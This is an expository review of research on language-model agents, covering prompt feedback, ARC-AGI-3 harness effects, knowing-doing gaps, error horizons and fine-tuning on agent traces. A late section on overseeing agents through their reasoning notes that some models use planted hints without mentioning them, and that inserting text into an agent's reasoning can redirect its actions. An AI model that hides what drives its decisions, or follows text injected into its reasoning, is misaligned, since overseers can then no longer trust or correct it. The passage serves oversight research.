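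DICE supports Verma and colleagues' claim that similarity matters, and it removes much of the manual work they worried about. It still needs successful traces from the same environment, so an agent that has never completed a task there would have nothing to store.

### When feedback lowers performance

Adding information to the context doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues started with a plain description of the MiniGrid task and added to it piece by piece: an instruction to reason step by step, a record of what each action had changed, the latest reward, the total reward, and finally the model's own summary of its strategy. They ran 100 episodes per prompt on two small non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

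In the empty 16-by-16 grid, Llama reached the goal in 98 percent of episodes with the plain description. Adding the step-by-step instruction lowered this to 94 percent, and adding the record of changes lowered it to 64 percent. With everything included, Llama never reached the goal, while random moves reached it 11 percent of the time. Adding the strategy summary to the plain description, with no other feedback, also reduced Llama's success to zero. Qwen's success rate in this grid fell less, from 100 percent with the plain description to 69 percent with everything included.

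Yang and colleagues think that the extra text draws the model's attention away from what matters and that the summaries may be misleading. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the results don't decline steadily as text is added. In the smallest grid, Qwen dropped from 92 percent to zero when the prompt included the record of changes, then recovered to 63 percent when it also included the reward. Such jumps suggest that small models react to details of the prompt's form as well as to its content.

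A failure in Dutta and Hsiao's experiment shows how a model's own summary can do harm. The agent kept looking for a lettuce in a fridge that didn't contain one. After the attempt failed, it wrote that it should have looked for the lettuce in the fridge, taken it, and put it on the countertop. This criticism repeated the false belief that caused the failure. Every later attempt began with the criticism, and the agent went back to the fridge each time.

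Dutta and Hsiao's agent completed 10 of 12 usable games. It failed four at first, then completed two of those on a retry after self-criticism. Ordinary ReAct completed nine games according to their table, but the text gives 67 percent, which would be eight. Twelve games are too few to show whether self-criticism helps on balance, but the lettuce game shows that an agent can't correct a false belief by rereading it.

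The step-by-step instruction had little effect in MiniGrid, changing the success rate by between -4 and +12 points across the two models and three grids. Wei and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting did little for small models, although they studied single questions.

### New tasks and reasoning models

The models in these experiments are either small or several generations old. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests newer models on turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43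 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Part of the reason was the harness, the program that connects the model to the games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the context exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at every turn. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning in the context and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

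This comes close to testing ReAct's central idea on a modern model. The standard harness removed most of the thoughts from the history. Putting them back, together with the summaries, nearly tripled the score without changing the weights.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did far better under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's percentage scores at different reasoning levels. The adapted harness keeps the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

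| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's results table. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so with the adapted harness.

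The change since March has at least two causes. On the standard harness, scores rose from 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Each model used the same minimal interface, so prompting can't explain much of this rise. The models had improved through training and perhaps size. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on an adapted harness, and that further gain comes from the harness. Comparisons that mix the two causes are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the adapted harness with Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard one.

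ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard harness because comparisons are fair only without provider-specific settings. OpenAI thinks a test should use the settings people actually use with the model. ARC Prize now reports both scores, since one measures how models compare under equal conditions and the other measures how well a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

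These results also limit how far Verma and colleagues' conclusion extends. The games are meant to be unfamiliar and come without instructions, so Astra probably did not succeed because a worked example closely matched the task. Astra also developed its own shorthand. Its notes on one game included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which describes an ordered series of moves. By contrast, Yao and colleagues had to give a model examples of useful thoughts in 2022.

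The benefit of explicitly asking a model to think step by step is now harder to determine. The closest evidence comes from comparing effort settings. On the standard harness, Astra scored 45 points more at maximum effort than at low effort, though it did worse at low effort than at none. On the adapted harness, effort made almost no difference. But these settings control how much a trained reasoning model reasons, which differs from adding a sentence to its prompt. The MiniGrid experiment added such a sentence only for small models without this training. Neither result supports assuming that ReAct's 26-point gain from 2022 would carry over to a model that already reasons unprompted.

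## Why good reasoning text can end in a bad action

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not where it went wrong. An agent can write a sensible analysis of its situation and then press the wrong button. The case for written reasoning has four premises:

1. The model has the knowledge that the decision requires.
2. Its text states that knowledge correctly.
3. The text keeps an accurate record of the situation as it changes.
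4. The action follows from the text.

Each premise can fail on its own, and each failure needs a different remedy. A calculator helps an agent that makes arithmetic errors, but not one that ignores its own correct results.

### Agents that stop exploring too soon

A model learns some of what it needs to know in training, but it has to gather the rest by acting. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* using multi-armed bandits, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In their version, the options are 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Each press returns a random reward around the button's fixed average, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The prompt lists the earlier presses and their rewards.

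Schmied and colleagues ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 64 games with ten buttons. When the models wrote out their reasoning before each press, the one with 2 billion parameters tried 40 percent of the buttons, and the ones with 9 and 27 billion tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. The number of buttons tried stopped rising after about ten presses, even when the smallest and largest models got 100 presses. The researchers call this greediness, meaning that the agent settles on the best of the few buttons it has tried, although an untried one may be better.

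The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also had a cruder tendency, which the researchers call frequency bias. They took short histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. Given these histories, the model chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even though another button had given a higher reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time, but it was still greedy.

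Exploring does use up presses, though. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 presses than the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard method that begins by trying every button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short, and UCB did better with ten buttons. Models of all three sizes did much better when the program made them try every button at the start. They could use information about the buttons once they had it, but they didn't gather enough of it on their own.

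### The right values and the wrong button

To find out whether a model acts on what it knows, the researchers told the 27-billion model to follow UCB. It had to write down the algorithm, compute a value for each button, and choose accordingly. After $t$ presses, the value of button $a$ is

$$U(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns more about the button. If the agent has never pressed a button, $n_a$ is zero and the value is infinite, so UCB tries that button next.

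The paper prints one of the model's answers. After eleven presses, the model had tried only blue and green.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Correct value | Value the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Each of the others | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

The model made arithmetic mistakes but ranked the buttons correctly. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and it pressed green. In its explanation, it described the untried buttons as a high priority for exploration but added that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

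Across 64 games, the model's calculations ranked the right button highest about 90 percent of the time. (The paper reports 87 percent in the main text and 89 percent in the appendix, while its table entries add up to 90.) After a correct calculation, the model chose the same button as UCB only 24 percent of the time. It chose the best button it had already tried 64 percent of the time, and some other button 12 percent of the time. Schmied and colleagues use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where the model states the right choice, or the values that imply it, and then makes a different one. More forceful instructions, including one to always prefer infinite values, gave similar results.

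The definitions limit what this result shows. A choice counts as greedy only if UCB would have chosen differently, which can happen only while at least one button is untried. In that situation, a calculation counts as correct if it gives an untried button the highest value, which takes no arithmetic. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the model can state a rule about untried buttons yet fail to apply it.

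In the printed game, the mistake also happens inside the text. The conclusion contradicts the calculation, and the action matches the conclusion. The premise that the action follows from the text therefore has two parts, that the conclusion follows from the calculation and that the action follows from the conclusion.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in agents that play Texas Hold'em poker. One prompt had the agent write four labelled lines before each move: its estimated chance of winning, the break-even chance for calling, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one hand, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the break-even chance at 0.167. Its rule was to raise whenever the difference exceeded 0.05, but it decided to call because it considered the hand marginal, and then called.

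Agents nearly always carried out the decision they had labelled. The move contradicted the label in 0.7 percent of cases for Haiku and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning model. When Wang's program instead inferred Haiku's decision from phrases in its reasoning, the apparent contradiction rate was 26 percent. Reasoning text often mentions several possible moves, and the program frequently picked the wrong one.

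Haiku was less reliable at turning its numbers into a decision. Wang compared its moves with a reference that a program computed from simulated hands. In a third of the errors he could classify, Haiku broke the rule it had just restated. Its decision was too cautious in 217 of these 218 cases. If Haiku had been unable to compare the numbers, it would have erred in both directions. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut these violations from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions.

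Better reasoners may make this mistake less often. DeepSeek's model broke its own rule in 3 percent of decisions, compared with 11 percent for Haiku. But its estimates of its chances were no better. They were within 0.15 of the simulated value in 64 percent of decisions, compared with 69 percent for Haiku. DeepSeek's model gets the relevant facts wrong more often than it breaks its rule, so a program that calculates the odds would help it more than advice to follow the rule.

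### What training on rewards changed

Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller Gemma models on their own reasoning, using rewards from the game. They deducted 5 points for any reply without a valid press. They trained the models on bandits from a pool of 512 and tested them on new ones.

After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons in ten-button games and lost less reward. It also copied the most frequent button in its history less often. This share of choices fell from 70 to 35 percent when the history had up to ten repetitions, but stayed high when it had many. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button further raised the share of buttons tried, from about 50 to 70 percent.

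The results for the 9-billion-parameter model are less clear. The main text says that training lowered its losses, but according to the appendix, the untrained version did better in the main comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 presses were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results.

They also trained the 2-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe, where each move affects later choices. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. Against an opponent that moved at random, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from -0.95 to 0. These gains depended partly on the prompt, which listed the legal moves. Without the list, the trained model scored only 0.45 against the random opponent.

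Written reasoning mattered a great deal during this training. A 2-billion-parameter model that practised bandits without it barely matched an untrained model that used it. Doubling the maximum reply length from 256 to 512 tokens brought the small model to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. But when the researchers trained the model to imitate 32,000 recorded games of UCB, it did about as well as UCB whether or not the recordings included reasoning. In this simple task, the model seems to have needed reasoning to find a good strategy but not to copy one.

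The paper's abstract also claims that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the researchers measured that gap only in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models struggled to compute the values. They then trained only the smaller models. Their results are good evidence that training increases exploration, but don't directly show that a trained model acts on its own calculations more often.

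### Losing track of a long sequence

A bandit's buttons never change, so these experiments don't test whether a model can use text to keep track of a changing situation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which a model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order solves every such puzzle. The hard part is tracking the list through many swaps, because one mistake can make everything after it wrong. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

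GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles at depth 10, 34 percent at depth 30, and fewer than 10 percent beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to half the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 to 31 steps across twelve models. On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, models that reasoned in text solved 17 to 42 percent, while models with access to a solver program solved 76 to 94 percent.

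Their explanation is that the chance of a slip grows as the text gets longer. If the error rate at step $i$ is $\varepsilon_0 + k i$, the probability that all $d$ steps are correct is at most

$$\exp\left(-\varepsilon_0 d - \frac{k\, d(d+1)}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.02 and a $k$ of 0.001. At 22 steps, the exponent is $-0.44 - 0.25 = -0.69$, which gives a probability of one half. With a constant error rate of 2 percent, the probability would fall to one half after about 35 steps. Under the formula, it falls to 95 percent after 2.4 steps. The close fit doesn't confirm the explanation, though, because the researchers chose the two numbers to match the same accuracy curve.

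In the comparison with tools, the solver finds the complete answer, and the model only has to enter the puzzle and copy the result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the gap an upper bound on the benefit of tools. The comparison still supports their advice to have a program do long exact calculations and let the model decide when to call it.

They also argue that the horizon is an architectural limit. In their view, it comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, so training can't remove it. Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. The researchers expected this to add at least 5 points if models failed only because they preferred reasoning of the wrong length, and less than 3 if the limit was architectural. Accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose by 0.9 points.

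This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because one unsuccessful training run can't show that a larger model, more examples or training by reward would also fail. Guo and colleagues themselves call for larger models and datasets. They also chose the 5-point threshold.

Their theory also has a gap. They calculate that attention has far more capacity than the puzzles require, so they blame a gradual loss of precision at each step. They found that attention spreads more widely as the text grows, but this accounts for only about 11 percent of the increase in errors that their formula requires, and they didn't measure the rest.

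Other comparisons suggest that the horizon can change. OpenAI's o3-mini had the longest horizon, at 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3 at 29 and GPT-4o at 22. Guo and colleagues think o3-mini's way of reasoning may explain this, and training can change how a model reasons. A separate work with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), estimates a horizon of about 27 steps for the older Llama 2 7B on arithmetic, proofs and grid navigation, whereas Guo and colleagues found 19 to 20 for newer models of similar size. The number evidently depends on the task and on what counts as a step. The twelve models lost track of long sequences, but none dates from 2026, and the ceiling remains a conjecture.

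### Notes that go out of date

An agent has an advantage over a model solving a puzzle without new observations, because each observation can correct its record. Some observations, however, show that something has changed without giving the new state. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with this property. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked file. From time to time, a background job switches the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't say whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history. For instance, a file that began locked and has been switched twice is locked again.

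Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete files targeted locked ones. With reasoning before each command, the rate was about 2 percent. It stayed that low when the program deleted earlier reasoning from the prompt, so the agent benefited mainly from working out again each time which files were locked. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning did help, lowering the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. This may partly explain why OpenAI got much better results on ARC-AGI-3 by keeping a model's reasoning in the context, since an agent in those long games has to remember rules it has discovered.

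Old notes can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi picked moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added an announcement that the job had locked it. When the agent acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if its notes were in the prompt, but in only 10 if they were not. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases.

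With a correct table of every file's lock directly before the command, Qwen3-8B still aimed 32 percent of its attempts at locked files, compared with 49 percent without the table and 6 percent when it reasoned for itself. The table only provided the lock information, while the model's own reasoning also connected that information to a choice of command.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

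Researchers test whether an action depends on the reasoning text by changing the text and keeping the rest of the input the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes several versions of this test. Researchers can cut the reasoning short and demand an answer, remove a step, or insert an error and see whether it carries through to the answer. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it.

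Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. Across 114 such pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 with reasoning written for the unlocked version. The history in the prompt still showed that the file was locked. When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock and left the plan alone, the action changed in just one pair. The agent therefore seems to follow the plan in its reasoning more than the facts stated there. However, when the job had also switched the file's lock, swapping the reasoning had little effect on the other model, Qwen3.5-9B.

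Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar influence in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small grid. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it would otherwise have taken. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only about a tenth of the time.

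By forcing the model to choose at many points in its reasoning, the researchers could also see when its preference settled. In the median decision, this happened about halfway through. When the model explicitly stated a choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. This is compatible with the effect of an added sentence, because a preference that would have stayed the same without interference can still be open to influence. The text before the halfway point may also have helped to form the preference.

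The same kind of test works for robots. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes making a robot's model act after only some of its reasoning steps and measuring how far the movement is from the one it makes after all of them. Skipping the reasoning entirely changed the movement little, probably because the developers had started from OpenVLA, a model that had learned to act without reasoning.

These tests measure influence, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, because text can steer an action and still leave out something else that mattered. In one well-known test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models trained with rewards mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The models in that experiment were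 answering questions, so the figure may not apply to agents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, whose reasoning can be functional, meaning that it improves performance, without being faithful. Training that rewards only success favors functional reasoning and gives no direct incentive for faithfulness.

### Thinking instead of looking

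An agent can also reason too much at the wrong moment. At each step, it can act and see what happens, or reason about what would happen. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It reports that reasoning models consistently favoured their own simulations over this feedback, and that earlier reasoning in the context can distort how a model interprets new observations.

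*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports that reasoning models often wrote out a series of future actions and made up the observations that would follow, instead of taking one step and waiting for the result. DeepSeek-R1 overthought most often when shopping on the web, but its long reasoning was useful for choosing tools. An invented search result is especially harmful in shopping because the rest of the plan may depend on a product the shop doesn't sell.

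The length of the reasoning is a poor measure of this problem. Longer replies helped Schmied and colleagues' small model, and fresh reasoning before every command prevented most mistakes with locked files. In Okcu and colleagues' study, the agent's preference settled about halfway through its reasoning, after changing six times on average. An agent couldn't use this to stop early, because the settling point can be identified only from the complete reasoning. A more practical rule is to act when a quick, reversible action would reveal what the agent is trying to guess. Further reasoning is easier to justify before an action that the agent can't undo.

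### Reading reasoning to oversee an agent

An agent's reasoning is good evidence of what it will do next if the reasoning ends in an explicit decision. In Wang's poker games, such a decision predicted the move about 99 percent of the time. Someone who reads the reasoning to stop bad actions before they happen should have the agent state its decision in a fixed format, because a program that guessed the decision from loose phrases would have raised a false alarm in about a quarter of the cases it could read.

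The reasoning text is also more informative when the agent can't do the task well without it. The file-system agent needed its reasoning to keep track of the locks, and changing the reasoning changed its commands. Developers can check this for their own agent by removing or swapping the reasoning in saved cases. If the actions stay the same, the text tells a reader little about what caused them. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test whether a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch more violations, so we still need evidence that reasoning that influences actions also makes oversight effective.

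A correct description of the situation is weak evidence that the action will be safe. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall blocked the way. Haiku's poker hand and the game with the green button show the same problem within the text itself. A reader who checks only whether each statement is true would approve all the numbers in the poker hand and miss that the decision contradicts them. A reader or a program also has to check that the decision follows from the numbers and that the numbers are up to date.

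Reasoning text without suspicious statements doesn't rule out a hidden influence, because some models used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The experiments with added sentences also suggest a security risk, since anyone who can insert text into an agent's reasoning may be able to redirect its actions.

Checking the action itself is safer than relying on the reasoning, where the environment allows it. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, a simple program can replay the history and determine exactly which files are locked. It could then block a command aimed at a locked file, however convincing the reasoning before it.

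## Fine-tuning on traces of completed tasks

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 2 both generated a sound rule and then acted against it, and more forceful instructions helped Gemma little. Developers can also change a model's weights through supervised fine-tuning on traces that show the actions they want it to take.

### What the training maximises

At each step $t$, a trace contains a history $c_t$, often a thought $z_t$, and an action $a_t$. Supervised fine-tuning searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded thoughts and actions as probable as possible, given what came before them:

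$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{traces}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t) + \log p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, z_t) \Big]$$

Suppose a trace records that an agent holding a dirty knife goes to the sink, and the model assigns that command a probability of 0.1. The command then contributes $\log 0.1 = -2.3$ to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the command contributes $-0.22$. When the traces contain only actions, the sum has no term for thoughts.

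Each of these log-probabilities is a sum over tokens. If a thought has 40 tokens and a command has five, the thought contributes eight times as many terms. A model can therefore improve its score a lot by imitating the wording of the thoughts, even if its commands improve little.

Observations appear in the formula only as part of the history. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likewise computes the loss only on the model's own output. The environment supplies the observations when the agent acts, so the model never needs to write them, and a model that has learned to write them might invent a result instead of waiting for it. In the ReAct experiments, however, Yao and colleagues trained their models to reproduce whole traces, including the text returned from Wikipedia.

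Developers also choose whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on written reasoning, reports that most put it before. That order helps the model break a problem into parts, but a small mistake early in the reasoning can grow and lead to a wrong answer. With the answer first, the model responds faster and avoids this problem, but it can't use the written reasoning to work out the answer, so any benefit has to come from how training on the reasoning changes the model's weights. According to the survey, the answer-first order is best suited to small models on simple problems.

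### From attempts to training data

AgentTuning is a good example of the whole pipeline. Zeng and colleagues collected attempts in six environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, mostly from GPT-4. They included one complete example in the prompt to get the model to write a thought before every action. Each environment scored attempts from 0 to 1. They kept only attempts with a perfect score, except in a difficult web-navigation environment, where they accepted scores of at least two thirds. The initial 35,341 instructions yielded 1,866 traces, including 336 from 954 instructions in ALFWorld and 351 from 1,485 in WebShop.

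Filtering the traces clearly improved performance. Zeng and colleagues report an overall score on which 1 is the average of the models they tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered traces scored 1.96 on new instructions in the six training environments, compared with 1.34 for one trained on unfiltered traces. In six other environments, the two models scored 0.65 and 0.47, respectively.

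This kind of filter checks the outcome but not the steps that led to it. Yao and colleagues audited small samples of HotpotQA answers and found false reasoning or facts behind 6 percent of ReAct's correct answers and 14 percent of the correct answers from reasoning alone. If those samples are representative, a set of 3,000 traces with correct answers would include about 180 faulty ones if ReAct produced them and about 420 if reasoning alone did.

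Next, Zeng and colleagues put all the traces into the same chat format, with the environment's outputs as user messages. Some of the database traces had no thoughts because they had been built from known correct queries, so the researchers had GPT-4 add thoughts afterwards. These thoughts may explain the actions well, but they can't record what led to them. A model trained on such traces learns to write plausible reasons for correct actions, which is different from reasoning faithfully.

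Finally, they mixed the traces with ordinary chatbot conversations, giving the traces a weight of 20 percent, and trained three sizes of Llama 2. They chose 20 percent because it worked best in the six environments they had kept out of training, so the results in those environments are slightly inflated.

### Who or what produces the traces

The source of the traces limits what a model can learn from them. People can demonstrate strategies that current models lack, such as repeatedly rewording searches, which helped expert shoppers in WebShop. But recording people is expensive, and a log of someone's clicks contains no reasoning unless the person also writes it down. Human traces matter most when the goal is to predict what people do, including their mistakes.

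Collecting traces from a stronger model is cheaper than collecting them from people, and the model writes a thought for every action. Its successful traces cover only tasks it can already do, but filtering out failures lets the student imitate only the teacher's successful attempts. The largest AgentTuning model completed 86 percent of 50 ALFWorld test games, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4, its teacher. That is a difference of four games, which is weak evidence that the student overtook the teacher.

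A model can also learn from its own successes. STaR, which Yao and colleagues cite, fine-tunes a model on reasoning it wrote that led to correct answers. This needs no teacher, but a model that never completes a certain kind of task produces no successful traces of it to train on, so the method mainly makes occasional successes more frequent.

When the rules of a task are fully known, a solver can compute the best action at every step. Its traces contain no bad decisions, but they don't explain the decisions in words, and many real tasks have no solver. A cognitive architecture such as ACT-R can also generate traces, but these record a simulated person's choices rather than the best ones.

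### ReAct's test and FireAct

In 2022, Yao and colleagues ran an early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning for agents. They prompted PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters to give only an answer, to reason and then answer, to look things up without writing thoughts, or to combine thoughts and lookups, as in ReAct. ReAct did worst at both sizes, apparently because the small models couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

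Training on 3,000 successful HotpotQA traces made ReAct the best of the four methods. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted 62-billion one, and the trained 62-billion model beat the 540-billion model under every prompt. Training on ReAct traces also worked better than training on lookups alone, so the thoughts in the traces helped. ReAct gained the most from training, but a researcher who had compared the methods only by prompting small models would have rejected it. All the prompted models were far behind systems built for HotpotQA, the best of which answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly.

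This was one family of models and one source of questions. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, extended the test to six models and replaced the Wikipedia lookup with Google search. They trained each model on 500 successful GPT-4 traces and tested it on 500 other HotpotQA questions. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Model | ReAct prompt | After training |
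|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 17.4 | 27.8 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 20.8 | 29.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |

Every model's improvement was too large to be easily explained by chance. None of the students matched GPT-4, the teacher, which scored 42.0 percent with the ReAct prompt and 45.0 percent when it reasoned without searching. Fine-tuning also cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7, because the model no longer had to read a long prompt of examples at every step.

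Most of these figures come from low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each large matrix of weights $W_0$ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, developers train about 524,000 numbers with a correction of rank 64, instead of 16.8 million, but training fewer numbers can lower accuracy. Llama 2 7B answered 30.2 percent of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues trained all its weights, compared with 26.2 percent when they trained only a low-rank correction.

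The effect of adding more traces varied by model. GPT-3.5 reached about 35 percent with only 100 traces and gained little after 200. The Llama models couldn't learn the ReAct format from 200 traces, but did with 500. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) describes a similar experiment on HotpotQA, in which an agent fine-tuned on 162 traces answered 27.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 32 percent for the prompted ReAct agent. With 512 traces, the fine-tuned agent did better than the prompted one in one of two comparisons and worse in the other. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 283 traces were enough to beat prompting.

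Training on one kind of question did not always help a model with another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ReAct traces from three sets of questions combined. The fine-tuned model scored 55.5 percent on StrategyQA, below the 61.0 percent GPT-3.5 scored with a ReAct prompt and no fine-tuning. Adding traces with reasoning but no searches raised the score to 72.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, none of the fine-tuned versions matched the 68.6 percent GPT-3.5 scored by answering directly. An agent trained only on traces with searches may search when it could answer correctly without searching, and a misleading result can then cause a wrong answer.

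### Tasks the model has not seen

FireAct's training and test tasks were all questions with short answers. AgentTuning is a harder test of generalisation, because its unseen environments include science experiments, web pages and a card game. The training data also allows a useful comparison, since Zeng and colleagues trained models on the conversations alone, on the traces alone, and on both. These are the overall scores:

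| Training data | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 70B, seen | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2's own | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Traces only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

Training on traces greatly improved performance in the environments that supplied them. The 7-billion-parameter model went from completing 2 percent of ALFWorld games to 84 percent. But training on traces alone left it much worse in new environments than it had been before this training. Adding conversations to the training data recovered the lost performance, though the model trained on the mixture scored hardly better there than one trained on conversations alone. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture scored slightly worse than the one trained on conversations alone, at 0.78 against 0.81.

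Only the largest model clearly learned something from the traces that it could use in unseen environments, where it scored 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this kind of transfer may require a certain model size, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single model. More varied traces might also help the smaller models. *AgentBank* (2024) takes that approach with more than 50,000 traces, arguing that earlier sets contained too few tasks to show whether open models can acquire general agent abilities.

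### Learning from optimal decisions

GPT-4's traces mix good and bad decisions, even when the attempt succeeds. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) avoids this by training Llama 2 7B on traces from a solver. Each trace is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards in a fixed notation, with no reasoning. The training objective covers the observations and rewards as well as the actions.

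The task is to manage a store of energy with levels from 0 to 9. At each step, the agent can work or charge. Working at level $s$ gives a reward of $s/9$ and lowers the level by one with probability $p$. Charging gives a reward of $-0.02$ and raises the level by one with the same probability, so it is worthwhile only if enough steps remain to use the energy. The agent has two identical charging commands, which makes the choice a little more confusing. Each task has its own $p$ between 0.5 and 1 and lasts 5, 10 or 15 steps.

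Zhang and colleagues generated up to 3,200 training tasks, with 15 optimal traces for each. They then tested the model on 100 new tasks. In each test, the prompt contained two optimal traces of the task at hand, and the program chose whichever permitted action the model considered most probable. The baseline was the same Llama 2 model with the same two traces in its prompt but without the fine-tuning. The measure is the optimality gap, the share of the best achievable reward that the agent failed to collect:

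$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\tau=1}^{n} \frac{\text{OPT}_\tau - R_\tau}{\text{OPT}_\tau}$$

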